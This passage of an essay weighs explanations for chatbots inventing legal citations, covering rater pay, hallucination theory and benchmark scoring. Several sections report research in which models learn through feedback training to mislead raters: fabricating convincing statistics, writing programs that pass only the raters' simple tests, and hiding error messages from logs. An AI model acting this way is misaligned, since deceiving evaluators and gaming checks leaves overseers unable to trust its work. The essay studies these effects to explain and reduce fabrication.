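The best public evidence on the real figures concerns Google. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, the Bloomberg reporter Alba (2023) interviewed contractors paid as little as $14 an hour to rate answers from Bard, then Google's chat assistant. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes, enough to check one citation at two minutes a look-up. Under Google's guidelines, raters were to use their "current knowledge or quick web search" to look for misleading content, and did not need "a rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness. In one worked example,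 an answer gave the wrong release year for the film *Moonwalker*, and the guidelines classed the error as minor.

Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". That second claim limits what can be concluded about training from the guidelines, which also cover Bard, not ChatGPT. But the guidelines do show that in the year of the *Mata* sanctions, a large developer designed a rating task in which looking things up was optional and time limits discouraged it.

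Pay has since become more varied. Generalists who review AI search output for errors can earn $50 an hour through the recruiter Mercor, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers up to $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. The same assumptions give the following prices at each rate.

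| Rater | Hourly pay | Three-minute comparison | Looking up 16 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog work, Philippines (Infobae) | $7.50 | $0.38 | $4.00 |
| Google contractor, 2023 (Alba) | $14 | $0.70 | $7.47 |
| Generalist checking search output (CBS News) | $50 | $2.50 | $26.67 |
| US doctor (Infobae) | $180 | $9.00 | $96.00 |
| US civil rights lawyer (PYMNTS) | $400 | $20.00 | $213.33 |

The check costs about eleven times as much as the comparison in every row, because the wage cancels out. The lawyer in the last row, at $400 an hour, may need less than two minutes for each case and can also tell whether the case supports the point, not just whether it exists. Better pay does not by itself give a rater more time. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor called Victoria says a client slashed the time for each task, after which she received no pay for assignments that ran over.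 Infobae mentions interviews with more than 30 such workers, nearly all of whom described shrinking time and falling pay. A rater in that position could lose pay by checking thoroughly.

A rater could also look up just one citation in each answer, which takes four minutes for the pair, and penalise the whole answer if that citation is fake. This would always catch an answer whose eight citations are all invented, but it would miss an answer with one fake among eight seven times in eight. With the limit at 0.4, such spot-checks would discourage wholesale invention but would still reward, on balance, up to three fakes in eight.

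These prices are high for a rater but low for a developer. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts. If one prompt in twenty drew answers with eight citations each, checking all of them would have taken about 1,760 hours at four answers a prompt, or $35,000 at $20 an hour. At nine answers a prompt, it would have cost about $79,000. Either sum is small for a company like OpenAI, so Naboulsi's remark that checking is too expensive for most pipelines needs qualifying. A rater with three minutes doesn't have time to check the citations, but the company could have paid for the work in 2022 if it had considered invented references a problem worth the money.

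### Raters who tried to check

Besides the cost of checking, another obstacle is that raters who make an honest effort can still approve wrong answers, and training on approval can make that more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks in which they could establish the truth independently. In the first, the model reads a question about a long passage, picks one of two answers and argues for it. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the second, the model writes a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counts as correct if it passes every test in a set that averages 34 per problem. They trained two language models of about seven billion parameters on demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards that imitate human judgement.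 For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar arguments by people without a time limit and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had judged programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

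The researchers then hired new raters to judge the models before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question, with the passage on the screen. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct judgements. Those judging questions received $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, equivalent to $60 or $30 an hour, so they had more reason to be accurate than the Google contractors did.

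Reinforcement learning raised approval in all three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely moved.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluators without time limits | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
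| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that the models got wrong both before and after. In the first row, the raters' final error rate was 58.5%, worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the set-up, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

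The question-answering model fabricated evidence both before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters found the later ones more convincing. In one example about open-access publishing, the later model supported a wrong answer with quoted economic estimates credited to named researchers. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." This is the closest the experiment comes to a fabricated citation. The passage that could have exposed it was on the same screen, but the rater had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read.

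After reinforcement learning, the model's wrong programs contained fewer of the errors that raters usually look for, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, and they more often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the one written before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Training had tested every program the model wrote, but only on the simplest cases, and errors became rarer in those cases. An assistant might change in the same way if its raters catch garbled citations but never look up neat ones.

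Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the true answers or, for programs, the full set of tests. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the number of wrong answers that raters approved increased far less. Because the two runs differed in the reward, this is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the damage.

Applying the result to citations takes some care, because the models were small and Wen and colleagues count wrong answers, not invented references. Judging an argument against a long passage is a support check, and a persuasive argument can mislead the person making it. An existence check is less vulnerable, because page 1339 of the Federal Reporter contains a different case however well *Varghese* reads. The experiment shows that approval can reward fabricated evidence when raters try to check and run out of time. It doesn't show how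 often raters would miss an invented case if they had time to look it up, though presumably they almost never would.

### When raters see only part of the facts

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse in theory what feedback training does when raters cannot see everything that matters. In their simplest example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer the clean log to an honest error message, so training favours hiding errors. In simulations, the level of suspicion at which the trained assistant stopped hiding errors matched the theory exactly.

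Write $s$ for what actually happened, $o(s)$ for the part the rater sees, and $G(s)$ for how good the outcome really is. The rater has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what might have happened given what is visible. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, ordinary feedback training treats as best whatever maximises

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

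A model's apparent score is the value an outcome appears to have, averaged over the rater's beliefs. When the model with the best apparent score is not truly the best, it must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the model's results by more than they would for a truly optimal model, which raises its apparent score. In overjustification, the model sacrifices real value to reassure a rater who would otherwise underestimate its results, for example by printing a long log that the rater doesn't want.

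For a citation, $s$ includes the text of the answer and whether the case exists, and $o(s)$ is the text alone. A real case and a well-made fake have the same $o$, so they receive the same score. If the rater believes with probability $b$ that a citation that looks like this is real, the score is $bg - (1-b)L$. With the earlier values, citing something scores higher than admitting ignorance whenever $b$ is above 0.6. A rater's general distrust therefore works like a detection rate, but it lowers the scores of real and invented citations equally.

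Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears in the unrealistic case of a rater who knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly. Such a rater knows what share of citations are genuine, so $b$ equals $p$. Citing then beats admitting ignorance only when $p$ is above 0.6, the same limit as for raters who catch every fake. This rater would never need to look anything up, but somebody else would have had to count the fakes for each kind of question. The raters who ranked answers for ChatGPT in 2022 are unlikely to have had such a count.

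Developers can't always work out what raters value from the comparisons they make. A rater might believe that 80% of citations are real, value a real one at 1 and a fake at −1, and never check. To this rater, a citation is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. A second rater, who doesn't care whether cases exist and values any citation at 0.6, would make the same choices. No algorithm can tell these two raters apart from their rankings, however many they supply. Lang and colleagues call the missing information the ambiguity, and they show that it can remain even when developers know precisely what raters saw and believed. In four toy tests, an algorithm that took account of the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three and failed in the fourth, where the ambiguity left the answer open.

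The theory assumes that the model in training sees the full situation, as the software assistant does when it hides an error. But a language model often has no reliable record of whether a case exists, which is why the reward condition includes $p$. The theorem also concerns models that are optimal under each objective, while real training stops earlier and keeps the model close to its starting point. The theory therefore gives the direction of the pressure but little information about its size.

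### Rare audits with heavy penalties

Economists have a standard objection to the idea that costly checks must lead to lax discipline. Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the chance of punishment and its severity. A state can then save on policing by making penalties heavier. The reward condition has the same form. With $p=0$, fabrication stops paying once

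$$L > \frac{g-a}{d} - g$$

If developers catch only one fabrication in 50, the penalty has to exceed $0.8/0.02 - 1 = 39$ times the reward for a good answer. Checking every citation in one comparison out of 50 would add about 21 cents to the $1.67 that an average comparison costs. On this view the $10.67 cost of a check doesn't matter, since nobody needs to make one often.

But Becker's offender pays the fine directly, whereas a rater's verdict in feedback training goes to the reward model. The reward model then scores tens of thousands of new answers without looking up their citations, and those scores change the assistant. An audit therefore deters fabrication only if the reward model learns from it to mark down fabrications that nobody has audited.

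A ranking can't record a heavy penalty, because it shows only which answer lost, and a caught fabrication can do no worse than last place. Suppose raters place a fabricated citation below an admission of ignorance in the 2% of comparisons where they catch it, and above it in the other 98%. The reward model's training loss is lowest when its predicted preferences match these frequencies, which gives the fabrication a reward higher by $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9. The admission gets the higher reward only if raters catch more than half of the fabrications, regardless of the severity $L$. On a fixed scale like Steinhardt's, severity can affect the score, but the penalty can't exceed the length of the scale.

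The reward model also receives only the text, not the evidence the auditor saw, so it learns from an audit whatever textual features the caught fabrications shared, such as an odd docket number or a reporter that raters happened to check. Naboulsi built a scorer that judges citations by such surface features alone, and an assistant can score well on it without citing anything real. If real and invented citations look alike, the reward model penalizes both. When half the citations of a given appearance are genuine, raters could catch every fake and the reward model would still score citing and admitting ignorance equally. If it did penalize citations more heavily, it would discourage the real ones too.

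The first row of Wen and colleagues' results supports this reply. The reward model in that row learned from evaluators who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet it produced the largest rise in raters' error rate. Wen and colleagues list the model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, without the passage. If that list is complete, the model learned from careful judgements but could not repeat the evaluators' checks without the passage.

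The reply is weaker for famous sources. A reward model is itself a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it may score a citation of a landmark Supreme Court case above an invented one because it has memorized the real case. Audits could strengthen this tendency, but it would help least with obscure decisions, about which the reward model has learned as little as the assistant.

Developers could also skip the reward model, audit the assistant's own answers during reinforcement learning, and subtract the penalty directly from the reward. Becker's argument then applies in full. Checking eight citations in 2% of the answers to InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would cost about $3,300 for each pass through them. The difficulty is noise, because a learning algorithm responds only to penalties the model has actually received, whereas reading about a heavy sentence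 can deter a burglar. A penalty that takes 40 points off one fabrication in 50 lowers the reward by 0.8 on average, and the spread around that average is seven times as large, so the algorithm needs many fabrications to distinguish the penalty's effect from the noise. More frequent audits with smaller penalties would reduce the noise. They would cost more if people looked up the citations, but a program could do it for far less.

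Lang and colleagues mention a compromise in which developers mix a few costly evaluations made with full information into many cheap ones made without it. They cite other researchers' work on finding the best mixture but do not test one themselves. For this to work with citations, either the reward model would have to learn something from the mixture about citations that nobody looked up, or the costly evaluations would have to cover the assistant's own answers throughout training.

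## The case that rare facts and rewarded guessing are enough

Under the rival explanation, ChatGPT could still have invented *Varghese* even if OpenAI had paid its raters in 2022 to look up every citation and they had all done so. The training text leaves a model guessing about rare facts, and three things keep it guessing afterwards: tests that give no credit for "I don't know", example answers written by people who know more than the model does, and the habit of supplying whatever a user asks for. Careless raters may make the problem worse, but the explanation doesn't depend on them.

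### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact arbitrary if it can't be worked out from general knowledge. For example, you could only know that a particular woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday if you came across a report of it. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen anyone write it down. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, under generous conditions. It assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model generates text without being asked a question.

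The theorem also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements. They call a language model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often, on average, whether or not those statements are true. Training on next-token prediction pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that consistently gave some group of statements too much or too little probability could improve its predictions by adjusting the whole group.

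If a million training documents each contain one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once, then removing a document at random has a 20% chance of removing its fact from the collection entirely. So one more document from the same source would contain a new fact about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

A calibrated model has to match that figure. It must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen, because 20% of real text consists of such statements. But it cannot tell which of the unseen statements are true, and if there are ten million plausible falsehoods for every fact, almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. With $\widehat{MF}$ for the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, and $n$ for the number of documents, the simplest version of the result is

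$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and it holds for at least 99% of training sets, whatever the learning algorithm. In the example the last two terms come to 0.00003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model produces falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time. Miscalibration is, roughly, the amount of probability one would have to move to make the model calibrated. A model that is 15 points out has a floor of about 4%, and at 20 points the floor has gone.

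A program that only recites its training documents shows why calibration matters here. It never produces a falsehood, but it predicts text poorly because it gives no probability to the fifth of future documents that contain something new. Kalai and Vempala also prove that the lower bound on errors can't be raised much in general. They construct a calibrated algorithm, useful only for the proof, whose error rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once in training.

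*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. The study trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records that list an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which fits the formula because the formula subtracts it.

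Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on synthetic biographies. In the smallest, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, hallucination fell by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came early. They think repetition works by making a model overconfident about what it has learned well, which leaves less probability for guesses. The paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, and film records are very different from case law. Still, the experiment does show the predicted effect when researchers deliberately change how often facts repeat.

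### References usually appear more than once

The lower bound on hallucination that Kalai and Vempala proved is the best-known theorem on this side of the argument, but they say it probably does not apply to references. They argue that publication is a form of advertising, so a typical article appears many times in the training text. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Except for publications so recent that nobody else has mentioned them yet, they see "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". They suggest limited model capacity as a cause, because a model's parameters have to store a great deal besides bibliographies.

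Kalai and Vempala were writing about articles and books, but their reasoning also seems right for published appellate decisions, such as those in the Federal Reporter, because several free websites carry them and later opinions cite them. It is weaker for an unpublished trial court order that no one has cited. Developers also remove duplicate pages from training text, as Kalai and Vempala mention, so five identical copies of an opinion may count as one. A model could see a considerable share of court decisions only once, but that is a conjecture until somebody counts them in a real training set.

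Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theory to cover prompts and models that can answer "I don't know". They measure the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The older formula was not useful for birthdays, because each person has only 364 wrong dates and the third term alone would be 300/364, or 0.82. The corresponding term in the new version is 2/364.

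Counting questions makes the floor more applicable to legal research, because a decision may be famous even though hardly any document pairs it with the point a lawyer needs. But the new theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. A case's relevance to a legal point isn't random, since a lawyer can work it out from the opinion.

In one of the paper's examples, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat assistants in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the assistants searched the web. ChatGPT placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007, each with a different wrong title. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The dissertation of an established computer scientist presumably appears in more than one catalogue and bibliography,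 so the once-seen floor does not explain these answers well. A better explanation is that the models failed to store a fact that appeared several times in their training data.

The 2025 paper has a more general result, covering such failures, that compares generating true statements with recognising them. For citations, the test would be half real ones, sampled in proportion to how often people use them, and half fakes drawn at random. The model accepts any citation to which it gives more than a certain tiny probability. If it rejects every fake but accepts only 80% of the real ones, because it never stored the rest, it is wrong on 10% of the test.

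Now the same model generates citations. If it is calibrated, it gives the citations it recognises 80% of its probability, as real text does. The other 20% goes to strings it does not recognise, and since fakes vastly outnumber real citations, nearly all of that 20% is fake. The error rate in generation is therefore about twice the error rate in recognition. In general,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{recognition}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

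where $V$ is the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of errors, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration. A citation that the model met ten times and failed to store counts against it just as much as one it met once.

This result means the statistical argument still applies to references, but it doesn't predict how large the error will be. Using it requires measuring how well the model recognises real citations. Poor recognition is probably due to obscurity, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation.

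Some requests have no right answer. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to stop there and admit ignorance, because ordinary text seldom does. Schwartz's request for federal decisions in Mata's favour was probably similar. A half-written sentence in a legal brief that ends "as the Eleventh Circuit held in" would leave a base model few ways to continue except by naming a case.

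### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

This argument applies to base models. Post-training can take a model below the error floor because it can make the model less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues add that anyone could build a program that never hallucinates from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, provided that it replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. We therefore still need to explain why assistants abstain so rarely after post-training.

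Kalai and colleagues largely blame tests. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Suppose two models each know 70 of the answers on a 100-question test, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If one model guesses on the other 30 questions, with a one in ten chance of being right each time, it scores 73 on average. The model that admits it doesn't know scores 70, so it ranks lower on the leaderboard, and a developer who chooses by score will choose the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a test-taker believes about the answers, some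 response has a chance above zero of being right, while an abstention earns nothing under this scoring.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected score of answering is

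$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the guesser in the example falls from 73 to −8, while the honest model stays at 70. (These scores use a penalty of 3, which follows from the paper's formula, although the paper prints 2.) Similar penalties exist in human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want them in the established benchmarks, because a developer can ignore a separate hallucination test when every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published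 a peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

The proposal assumes that models have some idea of when they are guessing, and there is evidence that they do. In one line of work that Miao and Kearns cite, follow-up questions about a fabricated citation exposed inconsistencies, so a model could partly detect its own fabrications. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Tests graded only as right or wrong reward knowing but not abstaining, which is a separate skill.

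It is unclear how far this explains *Varghese*. The arithmetic for a single test question is beyond dispute, but the effect of tests on training is less certain. Kalai and colleagues analyse how benchmarks score answers and do not measure how much those scores change what developers train models to do. None of the ten benchmarks tests legal citations either.

Another difficulty is that accurate right-or-wrong grading gives little incentive to guess at obscure citations. A guess among four multiple-choice options earns a quarter of a point on average. A guess at the name, volume and page of an obscure decision earns almost nothing, because it is almost never right, and a guess at a question with no answer earns exactly nothing. A strict grader who looks everything up therefore gives invented cases almost the same average score as "I don't know", while raters who look nothing up give them full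 credit. The testing argument explains fabricated citations only if the habit of always answering spreads from questions where guessing raises the score to questions where it doesn't. That seems plausible for a system that learns general habits, but it doesn't follow from the expected scores alone.

Some of the benchmarks also resemble the careless rater more than the strict one. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such a grader may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. The proposed penalty has the same weakness, since a grader can only subtract points for errors it notices. If the threshold is 0.75 and the grader detects a share $d$ of wrong answers, then under the reward condition from the approval argument, inventing a source increases the expected score whenever $d$ is below 0.25. The proposed fix for rewarded guessing therefore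 depends on sources being looked up, and the other explanation attributes invented sources to the lack of that check.

Giving a model web search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Demonstrations by people who know more than the model

Before feedback training, a model learns to imitate good answers written by people, and this stage could teach it to fabricate citations even if the writers were scrupulous. John Schulman of OpenAI made this argument in a 2023 talk. Suppose a contractor who knows aviation law answers a question by citing a real decision that they have checked. Training makes the model more likely to produce the contractor's words even if it has no memory of that decision. Because it can't connect the question to a case it never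 stored, it can only learn the general pattern that a question like this calls for a confident citation in this format. The next time it gets such a question, it will produce a citation in that format and fill in whatever details sound most fluent.

Conversely, if the writer of a demonstration says "I don't know" about something the model has stored, the model learns to withhold information it has. An ideal demonstration would match what the model has stored, but the writer cannot see that.

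The experiment researchers usually cite for this is Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* It varied how much of the fine-tuning data was new to the model, and the model hallucinated more as the proportion of new facts rose. Kalai and colleagues add, from the same work, that hallucination can fall at first and only later increase. So the harm probably depends on how long the training lasts, as well as on what is in it. *Gradual Learning* (2024), which builds on the experiment, reports that fine-tuning instead on facts the model would probably get right improves accuracy on new questions.

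*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings about what a model learns from fine-tuning that are relevant to citations. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it cannot answer, it imitates the responses that went with unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. And after a model has learned a new fact, the words of that answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The same paper objects that earlier studies mostly used short factual questions and mixed familiar and unfamiliar facts, which makes it hard to tell which kind of example caused the hallucinations. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) takes it as established that fine-tuning has this effect and looks for a way to fix it.

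The imitation finding is the most useful of these because it implies a fix. If a model answers unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in its training data, developers can test the model first and write "I don't know" as the training answer to each question it fails. If those examples instead contain confident answers with citations, the model will answer unfamiliar questions the same way.

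Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much this mattered for ChatGPT, because the share of InstructGPT demonstrations that contained references to real sources is not public. A few hundred such examples might be enough to teach the citation format, but the experiments used short facts rather than citations, and a base model already knows the format. Demonstrations would add the rule that an assistant uses it when asked.

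### Doing what the user asks

The last and simplest part of the explanation is that companies train assistants to follow instructions, so a user who asks for sources gets text that looks like sources. Naboulsi calls this the obvious rival to his own hypothesis. He writes that a model following the instruction "cite sources" without being able to look anything up will fabricate them as a side effect, "with no reward exploited at all".

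Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT fits this explanation well, because ChatGPT cited no cases until he asked for case law. If fabrication were mainly a way to please whoever judges the answer, one might expect invented cases in the first reply too, where they would have made the argument look stronger.

It is hard to tell by experiment whether a model fabricates citations because it is obeying a request or because training rewarded fabrication. Naboulsi found that assistants fabricated more when asked for citations than when asked for an answer of similar length, so the increase can't be explained by longer answers having more room for errors. But a model that has learned to please and a model that has learned to obey would both supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that telling them apart would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

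Obedience is also an odd name for this behavior. Schwartz asked for cases, and *Varghese* isn't one, so an invented decision satisfies his request only if the answer is judged by its form. Ouyang and colleagues' raters judged whether an answer followed the instruction. If they accepted a string that looked like a citation as compliance, then the obedience explanation is the same as the unchecked-approval explanation. The two differ only if the model learned to comply from something other than those ratings. Demonstrations could teach that, and so could ordinary requests for lists, poems and summaries, where producing the right form is most of the task. A model that has complied with thousands of those requests may treat a request for cases as one more request for a certain kind of text.

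### Where the two explanations disagree

Each explanation allows for the other's causes, but they differ on which cause has to change before fabrication falls. This leads to different expectations in a few situations.

| Situation | If unchecked approval is the main cause | If rare facts and rewarded guessing are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Base model asked to continue a text that cites sources | Fabricates less, per citation, than the assistant made from it | Already fabricates about as often |
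| Stage at which the rate rises | Ranking and reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, if at all |
| Equally obscure sources, one costly to look up and one free | More fabrication for the costly one | No difference |
| Perfect checker, with "I don't know" scored as before | Fabrication nearly disappears | Little change until "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer |

Base models are hard to compare with assistants, although in principle they offer the cleanest contrast because they were never trained on raters' judgments. Most of the base models that Naboulsi tested largely stopped citing anything when he asked for sources, so their low fabrication rates came partly from ignoring the request. Counting fabrications per answer would make such models look more honest than they are, because an answer with no citations contains no fabricated ones. A fair comparison counts fabrications per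 citation and gives the base model a text that it would naturally continue with a reference. Timing also matters, because ranking cannot have caused a rise in fabrication that was complete before anyone ranked an answer.

Both explanations predict more fabrication for obscure sources, since a model that has memorized a source can cite it without inventing one. They can be told apart only by comparing sources that are equally obscure but not equally easy to look up. This comparison is difficult because paywalled articles are also less likely to be in the training text. A researcher would have to match sources by how often the training text mentions them, not just by how often scholars cite them.

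Naboulsi proposed another comparison, between questions whose answer is a real but little-cited source and questions that have no answer. He reasoned that a model that fabricates from ignorance should behave similarly on both, since it can answer neither, while a model that fabricates for reward should behave differently, because an honest answer looks different in the two cases. His reasoning seems doubtful. A rater who looks nothing up cannot tell an invented answer to one kind of question from an invented answer to the other, so a model rewarded by such raters should also behave similarly on both. And if the model did behave differently, it could be because it faintly remembered the little-cited source.

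A perfect checker is the most practical of these tests, because developers can come close to building one that verifies whether a cited paper exists. The result depends on how they score an admission of ignorance. If raters already preferred "I don't know" to a fabrication they had caught, catching every fabrication should be enough to end the habit. If the scoring treats the two alike, as most of the benchmarks do, a perfect checker gives an assistant no incentive to stop fabricating, and the habits it learned from demonstrations would persist. If an experiment introduces the checker and a reward for abstaining together, researchers cannot tell which one caused the change. Even if the checker alone ended fabrication, that would not prove that careless approval had started it, because reinforcement learning can remove a habit that came from somewhere else.

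## Whether fabrication follows the cost of checking or the obscurity of the source

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to sort sources both by how often the training text mentions them and by how much work it takes to check whether they exist.

| | Easy to look up | Hard to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Often mentioned | A landmark Supreme Court decision | A much-discussed memo that only one archive holds |
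| Rarely mentioned | An uncited district court opinion, free online | An unpublished order in a county courthouse |

Both explanations predict more fabrication in the bottom row, but only unchecked approval predicts more in the right-hand column.

Nobody seems to have published a test that separates the effect of checking costs on fabricated citations from the effect of the source's obscurity. Researchers who study court cases and academic references have varied obscurity while the cost of a look-up stayed about the same, or changed in ways they didn't measure. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, come closer to testing the effect of checking costs, but they study errors about images. All these researchers check the answers systematically, so they avoid the bias of court databases, which contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

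### Famous and obscure court cases

In the largest study in law, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked about real cases and did not request citations to support an argument. They drew 5,000 federal cases each from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They put fourteen kinds of question to ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, in more than 800,000 queries. The easy questions covered facts printed at the top of an opinion, such as which court decided the case and who wrote for the majority. Others asked for something from the opinion itself, such as a quotation or a case it cites. The hardest were about the facts, the core legal question or the holding, which is the rule that later courts take from the decision.

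For nine of the questions, Dahl and colleagues compared the answers with existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one answer is false, but this method gives only a minimum error rate because it misses false answers that agree.

On questions with a recorded answer, error rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on district court cases. Checking that a case exists is about equally easy at all three levels, because every case in the sample appears in a printed reporter and the opinions are in the public domain. Errors therefore increased with obscurity while the difficulty of checking hardly changed, as the rare-facts explanation predicts.

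Some of the difference between court levels may exist because some answers are easier to guess. When the question is which court decided a case, the citation identifies the reporter. The *U.S. Reports* cover one court, the *Federal Reporter* 13 and the *Federal Supplement* 94, so a model that knows nothing about a Supreme Court case can still name the court from the citation.

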